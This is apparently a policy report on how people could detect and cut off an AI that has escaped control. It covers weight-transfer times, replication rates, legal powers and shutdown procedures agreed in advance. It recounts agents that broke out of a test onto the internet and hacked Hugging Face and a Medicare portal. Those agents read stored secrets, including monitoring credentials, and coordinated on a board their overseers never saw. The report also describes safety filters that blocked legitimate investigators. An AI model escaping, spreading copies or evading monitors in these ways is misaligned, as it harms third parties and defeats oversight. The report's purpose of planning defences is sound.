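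An incomplete cut-off would delay the AI only briefly if its copies doubled daily. If the coalition removed 99% of 16,384 copies, the remaining 164 would grow back to the original number in under seven days. To shrink the population steadily, the coalition would have to remove more than half of the copies every day, or about 9% a day if they doubled weekly.

Nobody has measured d, and growth of this kind could not continue for long. At 12 H100 chips per copy, 16,384 copies of DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 200,000 chips, which would rent for about $15 million a day. An AI that earned as much as the LockBit gang, roughly $10 million a month, could pay for about 350 copies. If it started with one copy and doubled daily, it would reach that limit on the ninth day. Stolen machines would raise the limit, but mostly for small models.

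### Who knew what in the Hugging Face incident

The best record of how long people take to organise comes from the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off, and went looking for its answers. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
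| 26 May | Agents in training got unintended access to the internet | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the agents' heavy activity crashed an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident | Security staff, who took the service offline and repaired it |
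| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but nobody knew whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI did not suspect its own agents |
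| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI's security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both learned that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

Forty days passed between the first unintended access and the security incident, although one team at OpenAI had seen some of the activity in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' improvised message board or understand what their communication meant. The leaders closed the route they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents found another route within about a day. In terms of the stages above, OpenAI made a repair without verifying that it had worked.

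The delay between the companies was shorter, but neither could end it alone. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by an autonomous agent but did not know who was running it, and OpenAI did not know that agents it was running had attacked anyone. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. This exchange, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, largely settled who had been running the agent.

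Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who was behind the intrusion. According to OpenAI's first public account (2026), Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two teams made contact. A supplier can likewise close a suspicious account before anyone has traced the AI behind it, though other suppliers would have little reason to join in until someone had traced it.

AI tools also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A coalition could avoid this delay in an emergency by choosing and testing a model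 beforehand.

The agents moved much faster than the people. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to controlling several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to hide might have used them.

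OpenAI needed more time to finish the shutdown, even on its own machines. By 23 July, its staff reported that they had shut down everything running the research models involved. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found and shut down one more version that had seen little use.

Better monitoring could have saved most of this time. OpenAI calculates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. But the company already had monitors of this kind in July and was not running them on these tests, which is much easier to fix than a lack of technology.

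### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

An earlier break-in took far longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 18 June, OpenAI's time, an internal agent researching medical spending failed to get restricted data from one Australian agency. It then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

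OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. Twenty-nine days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

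Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the Guardian, adds that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two days later and said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Any firm that suspects its own AI will have to choose between warning others early and waiting until it has a complete account. An early warning may be wrong and embarrasses the firm, but waiting leaves others less time to act.

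These delays are probably longer than they would be in an emergency, because the activity was nearly two months old when OpenAI found it and the damage seemed slight. But they show how slowly a warning can travel when nobody has agreed in advance whom to call. Services Australia first asked for details 12 days after OpenAI's email, even though only one company and one government were involved and they agreed on the facts.

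### How long a refusal takes to bite

Once suppliers have decided to cut off an AI, the time it has left depends on what they withhold. Cloud firms can act fastest and chipmakers slowest. Cutting electricity falls in between, because data centres have backup generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

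News reports describe several failures of this kind in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In February 2025, a fault on a high-voltage line made about 40 of them switch to backup power at once, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid*. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that a substation fire in summer 2025 left data centres in Loudoun County on backup power for several days. Operators can also have more diesel delivered, so a coalition that cut off the power would need the fuel companies to refuse deliveries.

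An AI that lost only its grid supply would therefore have a warning and perhaps several days to copy itself elsewhere before its machines stopped. A coalition would do better to cut the network links first, so that no data could leave the building, and then the power.

Cutting off many sites at once could also endanger everyone else's supply. A grid must balance generation and demand, and in the February 2025 case the operator had to act quickly when so much demand disappeared. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, a newsletter, describes a larger event near Washington, in which 3.1 gigawatts of demand vanished in about 30 seconds and lights flickered as far away as Chicago. The grid operator would probably insist that a coalition shut down dozens of data centres in steps, which would give the sites cut later more time.

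The number of data centres that will run on their own power plants is uncertain. Axios reports that investors know little about how reliable off-grid sites are, and that S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, partly because of its spending on data centres and on-site power. If these doubts push developers back to the grid, utilities will keep control they might otherwise have lost, though that control is slow to use.

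### What slows the AI

An AI also needs time to move, because it has to send its weights to another machine. Larger models take longer to send. The table assumes one byte per parameter and compares a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second with a link of one gigabit a second.

| Model size | Weights | Time at 60 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 1 hour | 4 minutes |
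| 671 billion | 671 gigabytes | 25 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 gigabytes | 8 days | 11 hours |

Data centres often have faster links than either of these, so the size of the weights delays an escape only if the operator limits outgoing traffic. The size is no obstacle for an open-weight model, because the new machine can download the weights itself.

Finding somewhere to run takes longer, especially for a large model. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, argues that a model is easy to copy, but a deployment using hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and several layers of permission. Building a second site of that size would take an AI months or years, and people would see it happening. This limits how large it could grow outside its original data centres, but would not stop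 it from running a few thousand copies across rented servers.

Speed also makes an AI easier to notice. OpenAI's agents gave themselves away on 4 July by using an internal service so heavily that it crashed, and responders looking into the crash found signs of the break-in. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to move more slowly, but it would also have more time. Even copies that doubled once a week would reach 16,384 times their original number if nobody noticed for 14 weeks. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records.

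### Where people would have time

In situation A, where a cooperative developer runs the model on machines it controls or rents, people can usually act in time if they are watching. The Hugging Face incident is an example. OpenAI's longest delays all came before it understood what was happening. Once it did, it could stop the tests itself without asking any supplier to refuse service. The damage to Hugging Face came from those earlier weeks, so the developer's time is best spent on detection and on getting one team's warnings to another.

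In Situation B, where the hardware is known but the operator will not or cannot act, there may be a few weeks to organise a cutoff or only a few hours. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent worked for several weeks before the problem surfaced, and nobody was trying to stop it during that time. The short deadline starts when the AI learns that somebody is trying to stop it. An AI with 5 trillion parameters and an unrestricted gigabit link could then have a complete copy elsewhere in 11 hours, if it had already found the chips to run it.

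A coalition in situation B therefore has a reason to organise quietly, as the police did for two years before they took down Emotet. This conflicts with the argument for presenting the evidence openly to all the suppliers at once. A closed meeting of the data centre operator, the network companies and the utility would get most of the benefit of both approaches, but it would be much harder to keep secret with twenty suppliers.

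Situation C, where copies run in many unknown places, gives people the least time, because they would have to repeat the slowest stages, detection and attribution, for every copy. If the model were small and its copies doubled quickly, it would probably spread faster than people could remove it until it ran out of suitable machines. After that, delay would do less harm because the number of copies would no longer be growing, and the coalition could clear machines faster than the AI replaced them if owners fixed the weaknesses that had let it in. Vermeer is more pessimistic, concluding that preventing worldwide spread matters most because there are no reliable tools against an AI that has already achieved it. A frontier model would spread more slowly because of the chips it needs, and a coalition that reached the few hundred firms renting them out might still have days or weeks.

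## Legal powers to order a cut-off

A government can speed up a cut-off by ordering suppliers to act rather than waiting for them to agree. A supplier that follows a lawful order has a defense if a customer sues for breach of contract. If every supplier gets the same order, each also has less reason to worry that a rival will keep serving the AI. The US government has forced a leading AI model off the market once, in June 2026, because it feared that people would misuse the model, not because the model had escaped.

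### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to reveal information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026).

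The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before the company could give either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the letter also covered its own foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. It asked AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to revoke access in all regions. Pingoru's log of service incidents, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), records AWS's notice just over four hours after the letter arrived.

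On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Spencer Fane, the law firm for a customer that sued over the letter, puts the time offline at 18 days in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The weekend after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had broken through Fable 5's guardrails and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that Amazon's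 method had led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic has the stronger argument about Amazon's findings, because it named the models it tested and others could repeat the test. Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Semafor reported that they suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the method, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this with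 it.

### Whether the order was lawful

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence when an export might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

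The weakest step in the government's case was to treat remote use of a model as an export. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some members think the department lacks it.

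An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers the argument that a customer could copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Export rules do not treat ordinary software as releasing its source code just because a determined user might reconstruct it, and according to the essay, there is no reason to treat a model differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. No court settled the question, and the customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

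### What the order shows about speed

The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a commercial model within hours in situation A, where a cooperative developer runs the model on machines it controls or rents. It is also some evidence that a supplier will report concerns about a company it partly owns. Amazon passed on its findings despite holding a large stake in Anthropic, although a source told Politico that the government had asked for them.

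This cut-off faced none of the obstacles that make one difficult. Anthropic held the weights and obeyed the letter, although it thought the letter was wrong. AWS did what its customer asked, so no supplier had to refuse anyone. Fable 5 did not resist. The letter did not require Anthropic to stop running the models, and American users could have kept using them if the company had been able to identify those users.

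In situation B, where the AI runs on known hardware but its operator will not or cannot stop it, a similar letter would go to someone unable to obey it. Commerce could write to the data centre instead, but an American firm that runs a model on American machines might not be exporting anything. In situation C, where the AI has copies in many unknown places, Commerce would not know whom to write to.

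### Other American powers

Several older laws let the federal government give orders to an AI's suppliers. Congress wrote them for wars, power shortages and foreign enemies, so each is in some way poorly suited to cutting off a suspect AI.

| Power | What it requires | Whom it can bind | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Owners of power plants and transmission lines | Using it to disconnect a customer |
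| Federal Power Act, section 215A | A presidential finding of a grid security emergency | Owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure | Any use at all |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A national emergency for radio, or war or the threat of war for cables | Radio stations and wire networks | Whether it covers internet companies and data centres |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Using it against an American-made AI |
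| Defense Production Act | A finding that an order serves national defence | Any firm able to supply what the government needs | Taking machines away from an AI |

Section 202(c) is poorly suited to ordering a cut-off because it lets the Energy Department order temporary connections and extra generation to maintain the power supply. In 2025 the department used it to keep the Campbell power plant in Michigan open, although regulators had decided that the grid did not need the plant. *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, describes the lawsuits that followed. The department could also expect lawsuits if it stretched the section to cover disconnecting a customer.

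Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer to authorizing a cut-off. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can give orders without notice or a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. One kind of emergency is a malicious electronic attack that threatens the reliability of the grid. Hacking of power companies by an AI might qualify if a court accepted that software can act maliciously, but it would not qualify if the AI were only extorting money from hospitals.

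Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the US president close radio stations in any national emergency, but wire facilities only in a war or under the threat of one. Data centres connect mainly through fibre-optic cable, which the Act counts as wire. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks Section 706 below export controls, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act as a means of overseeing AI.

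Emergency economic powers let the US president forbid transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, so they can be used at every commercial layer an AI depends on. They are the legal basis for the Commerce Department's proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. They would suit a case in which a foreign company ran an AI on American machines. If an American company had lost control of its own model, the government would have to find a foreign threat before using these powers, perhaps by pointing to copies running abroad.

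The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. In principle, the government could order so much computing from a cloud firm that none remained for the suspect AI. This would be a roundabout way to shut the AI down, and the firm would decide which machines to free first unless the order named them. The Act protects a company from paying damages for obeying. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, but not that protection.

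### Going to court

Courts have more experience with cut-offs, because they authorise botnet takedowns. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order in a day without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break it. An AI cannot be a defendant, so the government would have to name the operator or the suppliers. In 2011 the Justice Department got such an order against the unidentified operators of the Coreflood botnet, and the defenders' replacement server then sent infected machines a command to stop running the malware.

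Judges can sometimes compel third parties to help as well. In 1977 the US Supreme Court upheld an order making the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, because the company was not too far removed from the matter, the burden was small and the FBI could not manage without it. A utility or network operator is in a similar position, but disconnecting a building full of other customers is a much heavier burden than lending a telephone line. In 2016 the government tried to use the same power to make Apple unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but withdrew when it found another way in, so the limits of this power remain unclear.

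A rule in force since 2016 might help in situation C by letting a single federal judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. The FBI used such a warrant in April 2021 to delete hackers' software from hundreds of private mail servers without asking their owners first. Agents would still need to find the copies of an AI, and the warrant would not cover machines abroad.

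### The Brown study's findings

Colgan and colleagues considered how these powers would work together against a moderately dangerous AI at a known site. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". They identified five ways a power order could fail today, including failure to find where the agent is running, backup generators that keep the site going, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

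Grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people far away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere before the court ruled. Utilities also generally have a legal duty to serve every customer in their area. They can disconnect a building at once for hazards such as dangerous wiring, but a utility that did so because it suspected a rogue AI would be taking a legal risk.

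The study covers only American domestic law and excludes civilisational emergencies, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. Excluding them seems right, because the law would matter most when the danger was serious but still disputed, which is also when an early cut-off would do the most good.

### Whether suppliers may refuse together

Without an order, suppliers that agreed to cut off an AI developer could be sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have applied it to group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. A company that wins such a case collects three times its losses, which could be a very large sum for a developer the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

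A single supplier that refuses to serve an AI runs little antitrust risk, because a company may normally choose its own customers. Several suppliers may also decide separately to refuse after seeing the same evidence. The antitrust risk arises when they promise one another to refuse, but a supplier in an assurance game wants that promise before it acts.

A good motive may not be enough to make a joint cut-off legal under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington raised their fees, although better pay might have improved the defence. Unlike the lawyers, most suppliers would lose money by refusing a suspect AI, so a court would probably weigh a cut-off's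 purpose and effects instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A refusal by Google and Amazon to run Claude would look more suspicious, because both sell competing models.

Several exemptions exist, though none fits neatly.

- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, which then have a defence against both antitrust claims and claims for breach of contract. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do. The government used this in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.
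- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange warnings about cyber threats or help one another to stop them. Its text also says that it does not permit boycotts. Congress gave it an expiry date and has had to extend it.
- Companies may lobby together, so suppliers can jointly ask a government to order a cut-off even where they could not safely agree on one themselves.
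- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In 2020 it promised answers on pandemic projects within seven days. Its answer does not stop a private company from suing.

The first of these looks the most useful, but officials would have to write and publish the agreement before an emergency. During one, the government could present its evidence to all the suppliers at once and let each decide alone, so none would have to promise anything.

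### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to create a clearer power. In their announcement on Lieu's website, they complain that Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. They also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

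The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service, and, counting their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it, long enough for an AI whose copies doubled every day to multiply more than 32,000-fold.

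The bill counts four things as covered incidents:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

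Only the second requires harm, so officials could act before people died. But they would have to determine that an incident "has occurred", and strong suspicion would not be enough. The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order anything from a restriction on one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which the government would verify.

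None of the four counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense for laboratory tests, in which researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, but it might also cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was exempt. The announcement presents the bill as a response to the break-in, so the sponsors presumably want to cover it and should say so in the text.

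The bill might not have covered the June order either. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not killed anyone, hidden anything or resisted a shutdown.

Its main gap concerns suppliers.

| Party | Whether the bill would cover it |
|---|---|
| Large developer that sells access to its model | Yes |
| Developer that uses its model only internally and sells nothing | No |
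| Cloud firm that resells a large developer's model | Probably, if it earns $500 million from the model |
| Cloud firm that only rents machines to the AI's operator | Probably not |
| Mid-sized firm that runs its own modified version of a model | No, if it earns less than $500 million from it |
| Data centre landlord, chipmaker, network operator or utility | No |

The firm in Colgan and colleagues' main example is in the fifth row, and its data centre is in the last. The developer that licensed the model would fall under the bill but could not switch off a system it did not run. The Homeland Security Secretary can revise the definitions by rule, which might extend them to smaller operators. Applying a definition written for companies that operate AI to a power company would invite a legal challenge. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals generally concentrate on who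 should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged about $66 million a day in the year to June 2026. A company with that much at stake could be better off paying the fine than complying, so the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the order is the stronger threat.

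A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and not replying would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These terms favour speed, which suits an emergency. But an order would have no expiry date, and the bill gives customers who rely on the AI no right of appeal.

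### Other bills in Congress

Two other proposals would let the government act earlier. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Neither is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

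Evaluators inside a company could speed up detection, the slowest stage of a cut-off, and might have noticed the warnings that OpenAI's teams failed to pass on. Approval before release would help less against an AI that escaped during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did. The Kill Switch Act would help most directly once something had gone wrong, so the three proposals mostly complement one another.

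### Britain, the European Union and China

British politicians have considered an amendment that would create a power to shut down data centres. In September 2026 the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. Ministers might be able to use their existing broad emergency powers instead. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to energy, communications or health services. These regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a minister have the regulator Ofcom suspend a network provider to protect public safety or national security. A British coalition would have some legal basis for acting against a data centre, but nobody has used either law against an AI.

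Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to tell developers of general-purpose models to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine those that refuse up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover models on the EU market and bind the companies that provide them, so they do not extend to utilities or to the chips inside a data centre. The process also relies on evaluation and dialogue, which suits a defective model better than one that is escaping. Data protection law has produced faster results. At the end of March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until late April.

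China's government has the most direct control. Its rules on generative AI let officials suspend a service that breaks the law, and its Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, restrict communications in a region during a major security incident. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. State companies run nearly all of the power grid and the main telecoms networks, so Beijing could shut them down without persuading competing owners. These powers apply only within China, and they would help a coalition only if Beijing believed the AI was dangerous.

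### The case against strong powers

A legal power to cut off an AI within hours leaves officials little time to find out whether the cut-off is needed. Suppose an AI is dangerous with probability p, stopping it at once would prevent 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and the shutdown would do 20 units of damage to hospitals, businesses and others that rely on it. An order is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. If more services come to depend on the AI and the damage rises to 60 units, p must be above 60%, and officials would have to wait for better evidence while the AI spread.

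The damage from a cut-off is likely to rise. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that AI is becoming essential to American critical infrastructure faster than its users are learning to manage the risks. In June the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, argues that the order hurt the cyber defenders it should have helped, while Chinese competitors gained ground. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had built into their systems over several years would be far more disruptive.

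Officials may also use the power too readily. All software has flaws, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American AI company's product whenever somebody reports a flaw. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Fear of a cut-off order could also make companies hide problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June letter might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. A coalition needs that openness to detect a suspect AI early.

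Governments might also use a shutdown power to punish a company. The Defense Department had listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same quarrel, though nobody has shown this and Sacks denied it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a related designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation in September. Such suspicions would also make a genuine warning less convincing to foreign governments and suppliers.

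These objections are stronger against the June order than against shutdown powers in general. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could let officials act first but require them to publish their evidence within days, with the order lapsing unless a court renewed it. It could also require compensation when the suspicion proved wrong, and make officials start with the narrowest measure likely to work. The Kill Switch Act includes graduated measures for regulators to consider, such as moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, either of which would have to be available before the order came.

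## Triggers and shutdown procedures agreed in advance

Officials with clear legal power would still have to argue about the evidence while the AI was spreading. A coalition could have most of that argument beforehand by agreeing on a trigger, a condition that sets off a shutdown step.

### How a commitment changes the game

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can bargain better by giving up some of their choices. For example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house could make a binding bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

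A supplier can bind itself in a similar way by putting down a deposit. In the example with twenty cloud firms, the AI could break the cut-off by paying the least exposed firm just over 5. If each firm had put down a deposit of 50, which it would lose by serving the AI after the trigger, the AI would have to pay just over 55. The deposits would cost the firms nothing if they all kept their word.

With an agreed trigger, suppliers also know what to expect of one another. Those expectations decide the outcome of an assurance game, in which each firm is willing to act if it expects the others to do the same. If the trigger is a public event, such as an operator's failure to stop its AI within an hour of a formal request, no firm has to guess what the others have concluded. The operator could still dispute whether the hour had passed, but it would have little else to bargain over.

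But a commitment still binds when it turns out to be a mistake. Schelling's buyer loses the house if the seller really can't go below $17,000. A procedure therefore needs a way to cancel steps, such as a panel that can do so within a fixed time. If the panel doesn't answer, the step should go ahead. Otherwise an AI could prevent a shutdown by blocking a few phone calls. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged agents works this way inside one company.

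### What a procedure has to settle

| Part | What the coalition decides beforehand |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Which observable event starts the procedure |
| Evidence standard | How many sources must confirm it, and how independent they must be |
| Decision | Who can approve or cancel a step, and how long they have |
| Contact list | Who holds each control, and how to reach them at night |
| Order of steps | What to cut first, and what must happen at the same moment |
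| Proof of compliance | How each supplier shows that it has acted |
| Compensation and liability cover | Who pays suppliers, customers and a wrongly accused operator |
| Restart rule | Who decides that the AI may run again, and on what evidence |
| Drills | How often everyone practises |

The parts might work as follows in situation B, where the AI runs on known hardware but its operator will not or cannot stop it. Suppose a freight company runs an AI agent on 16 of its own servers, in a rented hall in Ohio. At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a bank finds that someone at an address in that hall has used stolen passwords to empty forty accounts. The company's own logs look normal.

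The trigger in the lease is met when two outside organisations report that an AI in the hall is using stolen credentials and the tenant does not stop it within an hour. The tenant cannot be one of the two sources, because the AI could have falsified the tenant's logs. The bank calls the coalition's duty desk at 9:20, and by 10:00 a network company has confirmed the report from its own traffic records.

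Before anyone calls the tenant, the hall's two network companies slow its outgoing traffic to a trickle, so that the agent can't send its weights away once it learns of the complaint. The desk then calls the freight company, whose managers insist nothing is wrong. At 11:05 the hour is up, and two of the three officials on call approve the next step. At 11:20 both network companies disconnect the servers, and the data centre's staff then switch off the mains and battery supply to those racks. The landlord needs no court order, because the tenant agreed to this when it signed the lease.

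To prove compliance, the landlord sends meter readings showing that the racks draw no power, and an inspector checks the cables. The old traffic records show that 120 gigabytes went on Sunday to a server in Frankfurt, rented from a cloud firm. That firm is also on the contact list, and it closes the account by 13:00.

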